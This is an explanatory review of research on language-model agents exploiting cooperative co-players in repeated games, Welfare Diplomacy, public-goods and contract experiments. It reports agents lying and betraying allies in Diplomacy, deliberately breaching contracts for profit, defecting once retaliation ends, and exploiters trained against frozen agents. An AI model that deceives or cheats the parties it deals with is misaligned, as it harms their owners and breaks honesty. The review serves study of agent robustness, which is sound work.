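# How adversarial agents exploit cooperative language-model agents

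## What exploitation means when agents play together

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next in the text it has received. A language-model agent is such a model working over several turns toward a goal somebody has given it. It makes offers, sends messages or chooses moves, sees the results, and acts again. Companies built the early agents to serve a single user, for example by writing software or running errands on the web. Agents that work for different people now also interact with one another, and those people may want different things. Researchers who study adversarial agents examine what happens when one participant in a negotiation, shared task or game is selfish or dishonest while the rest are inclined to cooperate. An agent's co-players are the other agents in the same game. An adversarial co-agent is a co-player that gains at the others'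 expense or works against their goal.

Two language models can play a game together through a simple setup of text prompts and a script. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) gave each model a separate prompt that described the rules in plain text, listed the rounds so far, and asked it to choose option F or J. Each model answered with one letter. A script then calculated the points, added the round to both records and sent back the updated prompts, for ten rounds in all. The models did not change between rounds, so a model's only information about its co-player's past moves was in its prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) also hid the game's name and labelled the moves A and B, because the game probably appears in a model's training data.

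Most such agents lean toward cooperation before play starts. After models learn to predict text, developers generally train them further to help users or, as Akata and colleagues put it, "to be benevolent assistants". Prompts also encourage cooperation, because someone who assigns five agents to one job doesn't want them to fight over it. Very little of this prepares a model for a rival. Piche and colleagues point out that developers train agents as if the other parties were a fixed part of the environment. Not every model leans toward cooperation in every game. GPT-4 mostly defected in the 2023 games, whereas every model that Piche and colleagues tried in 2025 began the prisoner's dilemma scoring higher than mutual defection would give.

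### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give a stricter definition. Under it, cooperative play, which maximizes the players' total payoff, is never stable, because if one player commits to it unconditionally, the other can exploit that player by earning more at their expense.

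The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs: temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S).

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
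|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each (R) | agent 0 (S), co-player 5 (T) |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5 (T), co-player 0 (S) | 1 each (P) |

Any values with T > R > P > S will do. The usual choice is 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Piche and colleagues also use for language models. A player scores more by defecting whatever the co-player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

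Repeating the game makes reciprocity possible, since players can cooperate with those who cooperate and withhold cooperation from those who don't. Suppose both players know the game lasts ten rounds. Two players who always cooperate earn 30 each. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 50.

Tit-for-tat is the simplest reciprocal strategy: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the co-player did last. Against the constant defector it takes the sucker's payoff once and from then on both sides get 1 point a round, so it loses 9 to 14. The gap of 5 would be the same after a hundred rounds. Tit-for-tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran two tournaments between computer programs around 1980 and saw it win both, the second time in a field of 63 whose authors had all seen the results of the first.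 Axelrod's explanation was that tit-for-tat never defects first, hits back at once, forgives as soon as the other side returns to cooperation, and is easy to read. (Forgiveness has a ceiling, above which stingy opponents profit from it.)

Tit-for-tat can still be exploited. The best strategy against it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when no round remains for retaliation, and wins 32 to 27. Defecting earlier would gain 2 points at once but lose at least 3 later. This exploit works only because the players know when the game ends. In theory, if both players will defect in round ten anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start, so two perfectly calculating players defect throughout and earn 10 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people rarely play this way except near the end. Many experiments on language models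 announce the number of rounds, so a model that defects in them may just be playing the textbook solution.

### Gain, loss and exploitability

In such a game, mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points. The exploiter's gain is how far the co-player scores above 30, and the victim's loss is how far the agent scores below it. Exploitation requires both a gain and a loss.

| Agent | Co-player | Score (agent to co-player) | Exploiter's gain | Victim's loss |
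|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 to 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 to 14 | −16 | 21 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects in round ten only | 27 to 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 to 10 | −20 | 20 |

In chess or poker, a single number would be enough to measure exploitation, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In a social dilemma, both players can lose points, so one player's loss may not equal the other's gain. The constant defector lowers tit-for-tat's score by 21 points, more than any other opponent could, but ends up 16 points worse off than if it had cooperated. The opponent that profits most lowers its victim's score by only 3 points.

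The same split appears when language models talk to each other. In Trust-and-Split, a game designed by Piche and colleagues, two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If the demands add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more can average 50 points each per round. Piche and colleagues trained some agents to raise the joint total and others to raise only their own score. The first kind earned 49.9 points a round with each other but 17.5 against the second kind, which earned 50.6. Compared with honest cooperation, exploitation lowered the victim's score by more than 32 points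 a round and raised the exploiter's by less than 1.

The owner of an agent cares about how much the agent loses. The adversary's gain affects whether a self-interested adversary has any reason to attack, though a low gain will not deter an adversary that only wants the joint task to fail.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also measure safety and temptation separately, but define them slightly differently. Their measure of safety is what an agent earns against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place. In the ten-round game, this is −10 for the unconditional cooperator and −1 for tit-for-tat. Their measure of temptation is what a co-player earns by always cooperating with the agent minus what it earns by always defecting. This is −20 with the unconditional cooperator and +16 with tit-for-tat, so a co-player facing tit-for-tat earns less by always defecting. They applied both measures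 to small neural networks playing Coins, a gridworld (a simple simulated world of squares) where picking up the other player's coin earns 1 point and reduces the other player's score by 2. Pure cooperators scored −58 on safety and −41 on temptation, while a version of tit-for-tat adapted to the game scored −16 and +33.

An agent's exploitability is how much the best available opponent could gain against it if the agent's way of playing stays fixed. With these payoffs, it is 20 points for the unconditional cooperator and 2 for tit-for-tat. The idea comes from games of pure conflict, for which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an agent's performance against its worst-case opponent. Game theorists also apply it to a whole set of strategies. *ApproxED* (2023), for example, measures how much players could gain by changing their own strategy while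 the others keep theirs. The worst-case idea is harder to apply to social dilemmas, because the opponent that earns most and the opponent that does most damage can be different players. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee for their agents, partly because such a guarantee is hard to define in these games.

Low exploitability is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. No opponent can profit from an agent that always defects, but two such agents earn 10 points each instead of the 30 they could have earned by cooperating. In the game Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent that defects permanently once its partner deviates from the agent's own version of cooperation. It was as hard to exploit as an agent that always defects, but it earned just as little when paired with a copy of itself.

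A cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates, does not show how exploitable the agent is. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both score 100 per cent when their co-players cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, tit-for-tat's rate drops to 10 per cent over ten rounds, while the unconditional cooperator stays at 100 per cent and gives away ten times as much. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated at an average rate of 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, both with no history of play and with a history length of 80. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 99 per cent at a history length of 1 to 25 per cent at 80. These results show how memory changes behaviour, but not whether the Llama model would resist an exploitative opponent or whether GPT-OSS-20B's defections protected it.

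### Who plays the adversary

Experimenters have three ways of supplying an adversarial co-agent, and a result means different things under each.

The easiest adversary to build is a script. Akata and colleagues used one player that always defects and another that defects once and then always cooperates. Against the second, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating, which a constant defector could not have shown. Scripts behave identically toward every agent, so comparisons between models are clean. A large loss to a constant defector is strong evidence that an agent is exploitable, because the attack needs no skill, but a small loss is much weaker evidence that the agent is robust. For example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Over ten rounds it loses 8 to 18 to the constant defector, who would have done far better by cooperating. A co-player that alternates between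 defecting and cooperating never triggers the retaliation and wins 40 to 15. Testing with only the constant defector would not reveal this weakness. Scripts for matrix games also send no messages, so they don't test whether an agent can be deceived.

A prompted adversary is an ordinary model that the experimenter instructs to get as much as it can, or to lie about what it wants, in its own words. It can flatter, bluff or make up an excuse for its last betrayal, which probably makes it closer to what a deployed agent would meet. When the victim resists, the result is hard to interpret. The victim may be robust, or the adversary may have played its part badly, either because its training makes it reluctant to lie or because it can't keep to a plan. Instructions do not reliably produce strategies. Piche and colleagues told a model in plain words to play tit-for-tat, and it roughly did so in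 the prisoner's dilemma, but the same approach failed to produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or in a similar game without messages. A loss to a prompted adversary does show that the victim can be exploited, but the size of the loss depends on the adversary's model and prompt, and a better liar might cause a larger one.

A trained exploiter is an opponent optimised to profit from a particular agent. The experimenter freezes that agent and optimises the opponent against it, either by searching over prompts or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever earns it more reward. Timbers and colleagues explain that freezing the agent makes this practical because a fixed agent is just part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary training methods apply. In a small poker game, a strong general-purpose player won 0.72 points a game from a weak agent, while opponents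 trained against that same agent won about 2.2, averaged over the two seats. Language models can be exploited in the same way. Piche and colleagues trained a small model that learned to profit from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split don't quite fit this definition, because they learned greed by playing copies of themselves and were not tuned against the cooperators they met.

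When a trained exploiter succeeds, it proves that a weakness exists, but not how likely anyone is to find it outside the laboratory. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training the exploit took. They compare a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the program that always resigns is clearly weaker.

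Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence than finding one, because training may not reach the best attack. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a poker player that calls every bet, whose exploitability is known exactly. The opponent won only 69 per cent of the maximum possible, while a handwritten rule of thumb won 99 per cent. Such a test therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a stronger exploiter can raise that bound enough to make comparisons between agents unclear. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game Diplomacy with a quick exploiter and with the best exploiters found. Two of the newer agents were less exploitable by the quick exploiter than an older agent trained to imitate recorded play, but that advantage was no longer clear against the best exploiters.

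## The view that cooperative agents are easily exploited

Researchers who think cooperative agents are easy to exploit believe that language models start cooperating readily but don't stop when they should. An agent that assumes good faith cooperates in the first round, as tit-for-tat does. Unlike tit-for-tat, it keeps cooperating after the first and second defections because it treats both as mistakes. Its co-player can then profit just by taking the selfish action, without skill, allies or lies. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative.

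This argument applies even to agents that play well. An agent can know the payoffs, notice a hostile move and still read it charitably, because almost any single move has an innocent explanation. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If developers test an agent with copies of itself, assuming good faith produces excellent scores because every co-player is trustworthy. In a group, one defector can take from several cooperators at once. The same reasoning applies to bargaining, where an agreeable agent may concede too much, and to shared resources, which one greedy user can exhaust.

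### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) gave early experimental support to the view that cooperative agents are easily exploited. It adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a player holds limits the size of its armies and fleets. Players exchange private messages before submitting their orders. The first to hold 18 centres wins, so one player's progress always comes at the others' expense and most alliances end in betrayal.

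Welfare Diplomacy changes the scoring so that each winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can, whatever the others collect. A player with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, and five points if it has none. Everyone does well if everyone disarms, but a disarmed player can't stop a neighbour from taking its centres.

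Mukobi and colleagues proved that general disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. If one player rebuilds its forces and attacks, the others can rearm and take enough of its centres to make the attack unprofitable. This doesn't hold if the disarmament is timed so that the others have too few years left to retaliate. So the agents needed both to disarm together and to punish anyone who broke the peace.

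Each turn, the agents received the rules, summaries of past messages, recent orders and the state of the board, then wrote private reasoning, followed by orders and messages. GPT-4 achieved the highest joint welfare of the models tested in ten-year games against copies of themselves. Its agents took unclaimed centres, soon began disbanding units, and did not rearm in any of the five games that Mukobi and colleagues examined. They also made no detailed plans in case someone else rearmed.

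### One exploiter among cooperators

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters. An exploiter first played exactly like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had ten or fewer units, or after three years, it switched to a program built for conquest. This program came from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* and was trained by reinforcement learning on the ordinary game without messages. When the exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing like the GPT-4 agent so that it could disarm and collect points.

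They scored exploitability with this formula:

E = max over C of [ min over i in C of ( uᵢ when C exploits − uᵢ when nobody exploits ) ]

Here C is a set of one or two exploiters, i is a member of that set, and uᵢ is the number of Welfare Points that i earns. The part in round brackets is how much a player gains by exploiting the others instead of playing like them. The minimum is the smallest gain within a set, used because a player with nothing to gain has no reason to join. The maximum is the largest of these minimums across all sets. Suppose one pair gains 12 and 4 points and another gains 7 and 6. Their minimums are 4 and 6, so E is 6. A positive score means that every member of at least one set gained by exploiting the others. With a single exploiter, the minimum has no effect and E is the largest gain that any lone exploiter achieved.

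One defector was enough to exploit the other six players. Two exploiters conquered more of the map between them, but their score was lower because they had to share the territory and the score counted only the less successful of the two. The victims did not defend themselves any better.

The agents' private reasoning shows how the victims saw the exploitation. In one game Germany was the exploiter, and by the spring of 1905 it had captured one of England's home centres and built three new units. England's agent, which had no units left, still counted Germany among the powers "upholding non-aggression pacts". France's agent, with a single unit, hoped that Germany would keep to its commitment to peace. That winter, Austria's agent noted that Germany's aggression was worrying but disbanded its only unit anyway. In another game, Russia captured all of Turkey's centres, yet Turkey's agent remained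 "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". Mukobi and colleagues called the agents "extremely dovish and credulous". These examples come from two games in which exploiters did especially well, so they don't show how common the failure was.

The formula measures only the exploiter's gain, but the transcripts leave little doubt that the victims lost too. The size of the effect is much less certain. Mukobi and colleagues played one game for each set of exploiters and reported the best of five sets, so one lucky game could have raised the reported score. But nobody had optimised the exploiters against these agents, and better ones might have gained more.

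It's also unclear how much of the loss came from trust. Some of the victims' errors, such as failing to move units to block a likely attack, could have come from an agent that trusted nobody but played badly. The victims had only a prompt, while the conquering program had trained extensively for Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models of the same generation to be the exploiters and found this significantly less effective. So the experiment shows that one selfish player is enough to exploit the others if it is also good at conquest.

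Under the ordinary rules of Diplomacy and with a similar prompt, GPT-4 agents planned attacks and lied. One, playing Austria, told Russia that it was leaving a border province as a demilitarised zone, then moved into Russian territory from there. GPT-4's assumption of good faith in the new version therefore depended partly on the game and its instructions, which rewarded disarmament. Human Diplomacy players who read the new rules thought that disbanding every unit was unlikely to work and expected betrayals near the end, though none had yet played the new version.

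These models are all old, mainly the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and their behaviour is a poor guide to agents in 2026. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), for example, newer agents responded to defection by defecting in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the relevant games. Later projects tested newer models in Diplomacy, but they used the ordinary rules and measured other things. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) scored how well a model played France against a fixed set of opponents. In *AI Diplomacy*, launched by the online publication Every in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 schemed against other models, while Claude models often chose peace over winning. That loosely fits the view that cooperative agents are easily exploited, but it is an anecdote from a game that does not reward peace.

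Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which reports prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Strategies that scored higher in one phase received more places in the next. OpenAI's models cooperated readily, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call "catastrophic in hostile environments", and in one of the seven tournaments Google's Gemini eliminated nearly all its rivals, including OpenAI's agent. The OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were small or old even at the time. Cooperativeness alone can't explain who lost, because Claude 3 Haiku, in the one tournament it entered, was more cooperative than OpenAI's model and still did better against it.

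### People and models with changing partners

A recent comparison with human players seems to support this view more strongly. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five models play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 rounds after telling them that their partner would keep changing. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones. All the models except Phi cooperated at high rates in both conditions. Qwen cooperated in every round, Falcon stayed above 87 per cent, and Gemma fell from 93 to 88 per cent with shuffled partners. Llama cooperated somewhat more with shuffled partners. Phi cooperated in 28 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with shuffled ones.

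These are small open models. Four of the five have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than companies' most capable agents have. Each model played only one 100-round game per condition. The prompt called the moves blue and yellow, told the model to maximise its points, and described it as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

The agents' scores do not suggest that they were easily exploited, despite their high cooperation rates. The game used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points per round, or 300 over 100 rounds.

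| Player | Points with a fixed partner | Points with shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon 7B | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma 7B | 289 | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 233 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 177 | 248 |
| People (average) | 212 | 157 |

Qwen could score 300 only if its partner cooperated in all 100 rounds. Gao and Raffo paired the models with other model agents and never introduced a defector, so Qwen had no defection to respond to. Its record fits tit-for-tat as well as it fits unconditional cooperation.

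Shuffling partners tests whether a model exploits others, not whether it lets others exploit it. A player who defects against a stranger and then moves on won't face retaliation from that stranger, so it has less reason to cooperate. A model that cooperates just as much anyway is passing up a chance to exploit others.

The people behind the human figures also had different experiences from the models. The figures come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), in which 92 people played with fixed partners and 96 with shuffled ones. With fixed partners, about a third settled into mutual cooperation and about a third into mutual defection. With shuffled partners, 76 of the 96 belonged to groups in which mutual defection was more common than mutual cooperation. These people saw their current partner's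 last move even when that partner was new to them, and many of those moves were defections. The shuffled models received no history of any particular opponent's moves. People may have cooperated less because they kept meeting defectors, an experience Qwen never had.

### Testing the inference with real defectors

An agent that ignores its incentives might also ignore a defector. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for both tendencies. Its game has six players, who each start with 40 units, and lasts ten rounds. Every round, each player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. The group's target is 120 units, and if it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that the players know. When that probability is zero, contributing is a pure loss, yet four of the five models still contributed when they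 played with copies of themselves.

Huynh and colleagues then placed each model in a group with five scripted players who never contributed. The group cannot reach the target with these players, but the model has to learn this from their moves. After six or seven rounds, even full contributions from everyone in the remaining rounds would usually not be enough, so any later contribution is wasted, whatever the model believes about its partners.

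| Model | Units given at zero risk, with copies of itself | Given beside non-contributors, before the outcome was settled | Given beside non-contributors, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B look much alike in the first column, but when grouped with players who gave nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contributions early and then stopped, while Qwen3-235B gave more than usual. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept giving its usual amount until the target was impossible to reach, then stopped. Ignoring the stakes did not predict whether a model would keep giving to a group that gave nothing. Huynh and colleagues conclude that cooperative play among copies "alone is not evidence of strategic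 adaptability", and the same results show that it isn't evidence of exploitability either.

The charge that cooperative agents cooperate whatever their partner does is fairly accurate for Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. Both ran without a step-by-step reasoning mode. Huynh and colleagues suggest post-training as one possible cause of such defaults but did not test it. The models' losses were not quite exploitation, though, because the pool still missed its target and the non-contributors gained nothing from the wasted units.

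The view also assumes that language-model agents generally start from good faith, which is no longer true of them as a class. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models against one another and against fixed strategies. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Between older and newer small models, the rate fell at OpenAI, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose at Google, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

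## The view that current models defend themselves and are more often the exploiters

The opposite view holds that an agent needs little ability to stop cooperating with a defector. A model that can add up payoffs can tell from the record of play that a co-player has given nothing for three rounds. It can also tell when a co-player never retaliates, and if it is prompted only to get the highest score, it has a reason to exploit that. On this view, the newest models in a mixed group exploit the others, and the likely losers are simple scripts, older models and perhaps people. Payne and Alloui-Cros saw something like this in 2025, when Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperative opponents, though the stronger evidence dates from 2026.

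### A contract that nobody enforces

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Bhavyesh Sajja and colleagues had agents carry out a catering contract over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in even weeks. In most versions, ingredient prices vary, part of an order can go missing and stock can spoil. The customer starts with 200 dollars and scores the money it has left plus the value it places on the dishes, while the caterer scores its profit. After signing, the two sides can't talk or renegotiate, and there are no refunds. In one contract, the customer owes 62 dollars before receiving any food and 6 dollars after the last delivery, so both sides get a chance to cheat.

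Sajja and colleagues tested how agents keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, using 180 ready-made contracts and programmed co-players. An unconditional complier earns as much as it can within the contract and continues to do so even if the other side breaks it. A conditional complier, the baseline for play that is both rational and cooperative, does the same until the other side breaks the contract, then stops for good. The exploiter never pays or delivers anything. This is the most profitable strategy for a caterer facing an unconditional complier, because the payments arrive anyway. It only approximates the most profitable strategy for a customer, because a caterer with little money needs the early payments to buy ingredients.

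The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer that receives no food scores 200 dollars minus what it paid, so its score also measures how much the exploiting caterer took.

| Agent facing the exploiter | Score as customer | Taken by the exploiting caterer | Profit as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional complier | 54.6 | 145.4 | −28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 127.9 | 72.1 | −19.6 |
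| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 145.8 | 54.2 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 143.3 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Conditional complier | 143.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 |

When two conditional compliers traded, the caterer made 49 dollars. Compared with that, an exploiting caterer made about 96 dollars more from a customer who always complied, 23 more from Claude Opus 5, and 5 to 8 more from the other two models. Most of those two models' losses were unavoidable for any customer who honours a contract with payment in advance. When the other side broke the contract first, the agents responded in kind in 89.5 to 100 per cent of games, and then met their own obligations in an average of only 0 to 22.2 per cent of the remaining weeks.

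Claude Opus 5 had the highest figure and was slow to stop in both roles. As a caterer it lost an average of 19.6 dollars, roughly two-thirds of its money, since caterers started with only 20 or 40 dollars. Even so, all three models did much better than the credulous GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy. Their task was also easier, because the right response was written into every ready-made contract, in a clause entitling either side to stop permanently after a violation.

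### Cheating a partner who complies

The same agents often broke contracts that their partners were keeping. The table shows how often each agent broke the contract first against the conditional complier, and what share of the classified breaches was deliberate.

| Agent | Broke first as customer | Deliberate | Broke first as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
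| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. That earned it 22 dollars more than the conditional complier would have made in its place. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed at first, then stopped because the ingredients would have cost more than the remaining payments. Difficult contracts don't explain this behaviour. In the versions with random prices and losses, agents broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer could fulfil them 95 per cent of the time as when it could do so only 55 per cent.

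Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether breaches were deliberate. For the agent's first breach in each game, Claude read the agent's reasoning from that week and the record of orders, deliveries and payments, then chose one of three labels. "Deliberate" meant that the agent knowingly fell short for profit. "Planning failure" meant that it intended to comply but lacked ingredients or cash, or did something other than what it had planned. "Misread terms" meant that it wrongly thought the contract allowed its action. Planning failures made up 65.5 per cent of Gemini's breaches as a caterer. Gemini also earned less in that role than the compliant baseline, as one would expect from mistakes.

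Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The labelling model made a single pass, and it belongs to the same family as one of the agents it judged. It had no usable reasoning to read for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, so the 94.9 per cent covers only the other 99. The classification is more convincing for customers than for caterers, because there are few innocent explanations for a customer not paying when it has the money.

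These results may not reveal a disposition to exploit, because the prompts told agents to maximise their profit or private utility and gave them no reason to keep a promise. When Sajja and colleagues prohibited breaches or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the agents earned less. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own score can also produce greed, but instructions mattered a great deal here. An agent told only to make as much money as possible will probably break some contracts.

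### Recognising a partner who never retaliates

An agent can cheat on the last payment without understanding its partner. In the contract games, the agents broke contracts about equally often with conditional and unconditional compliers. The two programs behave identically until a breach, so the agents couldn't tell them apart. Exploiting a weak partner for longer requires recognising the weakness, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model as it does so.

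The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, because they needed access to its internal calculations. It played 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma against each of five scripts, with thirty rounds per game and the usual payoffs. One script always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one cooperated until the model first defected and then defected for good. The model had access to only the last ten rounds and was not told when the game would end. Its prompt put the chance of another round at 70 per cent each time.

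Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers cut the text off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent is this, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which let them trace how its belief and intended move changed as it reasoned. In round 14 of one game against the constant cooperator, the model's belief about its opponent wavered until it wrote that the opponent had always cooperated, whatever the model did. About five sentences later, the probability of defection rose abruptly and stayed high.

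The average probability that the model assigned to the correct description of the constant cooperator also rose over the three ten-round blocks, from 0.65 to 0.98 and then 1.0. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98. For all five opponents, changes in belief within the model's reasoning predicted later changes in its intended move better than changes in the intended move predicted later changes in belief. In one complete game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the other 23. It earned 136 points, 46 more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and its partner earned 21, which was 69 fewer.

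The model also defended itself well against the constant defector. By the end of its reasoning, it identified that opponent 96 per cent of the time and put an average probability of 94 per cent on defecting. But it defected nearly as readily against more cooperative partners. Cooperation would have paid best against tit-for-tat, yet the model's probability of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat's visible record is identical to a constant defector's. The model also abandoned correct answers. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

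So part of this model's resistance to defectors comes from a general tendency to defect when unsure, which also loses it partners worth keeping. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested only this model, which is far smaller than the agents in the contract games. Their experiment is better evidence of how a model comes to exploit a partner than of how often current models do.

### A staged betrayal

An agent that retaliates forever is hard to exploit, but it can't recover from a misunderstanding. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether an agent based on Google's Gemini Pro would both retaliate and make peace. Two agents played firms that each choose how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the less each unit earns:

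profit = own output × (15 − total output)

Both agents started at 5 units, where neither could gain by changing its output alone, and each earned a profit of 25. One agent then cut its output, the other followed, and by round five both were at 3.75, where their joint profit is highest and each makes about 28.1. In round six, the experimenters overrode one agent and set its output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. If the other agent had stayed at 3.75, the defector's profit would have risen to 31.6 and the victim's would have fallen to 21.1. Instead, the victim raised its output to 5. In round seven, the experimenters cut the defector's output to 2.5, well below its cooperative level, and the victim went back to 3.75. GPT-4 had not shown this forgiveness in the 2023 games.

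Yao and colleagues interpret the victim's move to an output of 5 as punishment. With the defector at 5.625, the victim's most profitable output was about 4.7, so producing 5 reduced its own profit a little and the defector's by more. But both agents also began at 5, and the victim may have given up on cooperating. Either response would limit its losses. The victim's instructions may also have encouraged the move. Yao and colleagues' sample prompt for cooperative play, written for a related bidding game, includes instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation. They report only one sequence of moves for the betrayal and don't say how often they repeated it.

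Towards the end of the game, an agent that had been cooperating began to exploit its partner. In round nine it produced 4.5 units while its partner still produced 3.75, and in the last round it chose the output that was best for itself. Affonso found a sharper change in ten-round games that reward cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in earlier experiments. These agents cooperate reliably while their partners can retaliate, but some stop as soon as retaliation is no longer possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's missing final payments fit the same pattern.

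### Defectors who hide nothing

The case for self-defence is weaker than the case for exploitation, because the defectors in these experiments were so easy to spot. A caterer who never delivers any food is clearly cheating. If it delivered one pizza too few, it might be cheating or it might have lost ingredients to spoilage, which the customer can't see. The constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma and the sudden jump in output in the production game were just as obvious. These opponents also couldn't lie, because they couldn't send messages during play.

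The exploiter in the contract games wasn't the most dangerous opponent available either. A customer who never paid ended with its original 200 dollars against a conditional complier, because that caterer stopped supplying it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually paid until the end and then kept the last instalment, averaged 366 dollars against the same program. Sajja and colleagues didn't test their language-model caterers against a customer who did this. Vigilance during the contract would not have helped the caterers much, because they would already have delivered everything by the time the customer withheld the last payment. Their protection has to come from the terms they negotiate, such as a smaller final instalment.

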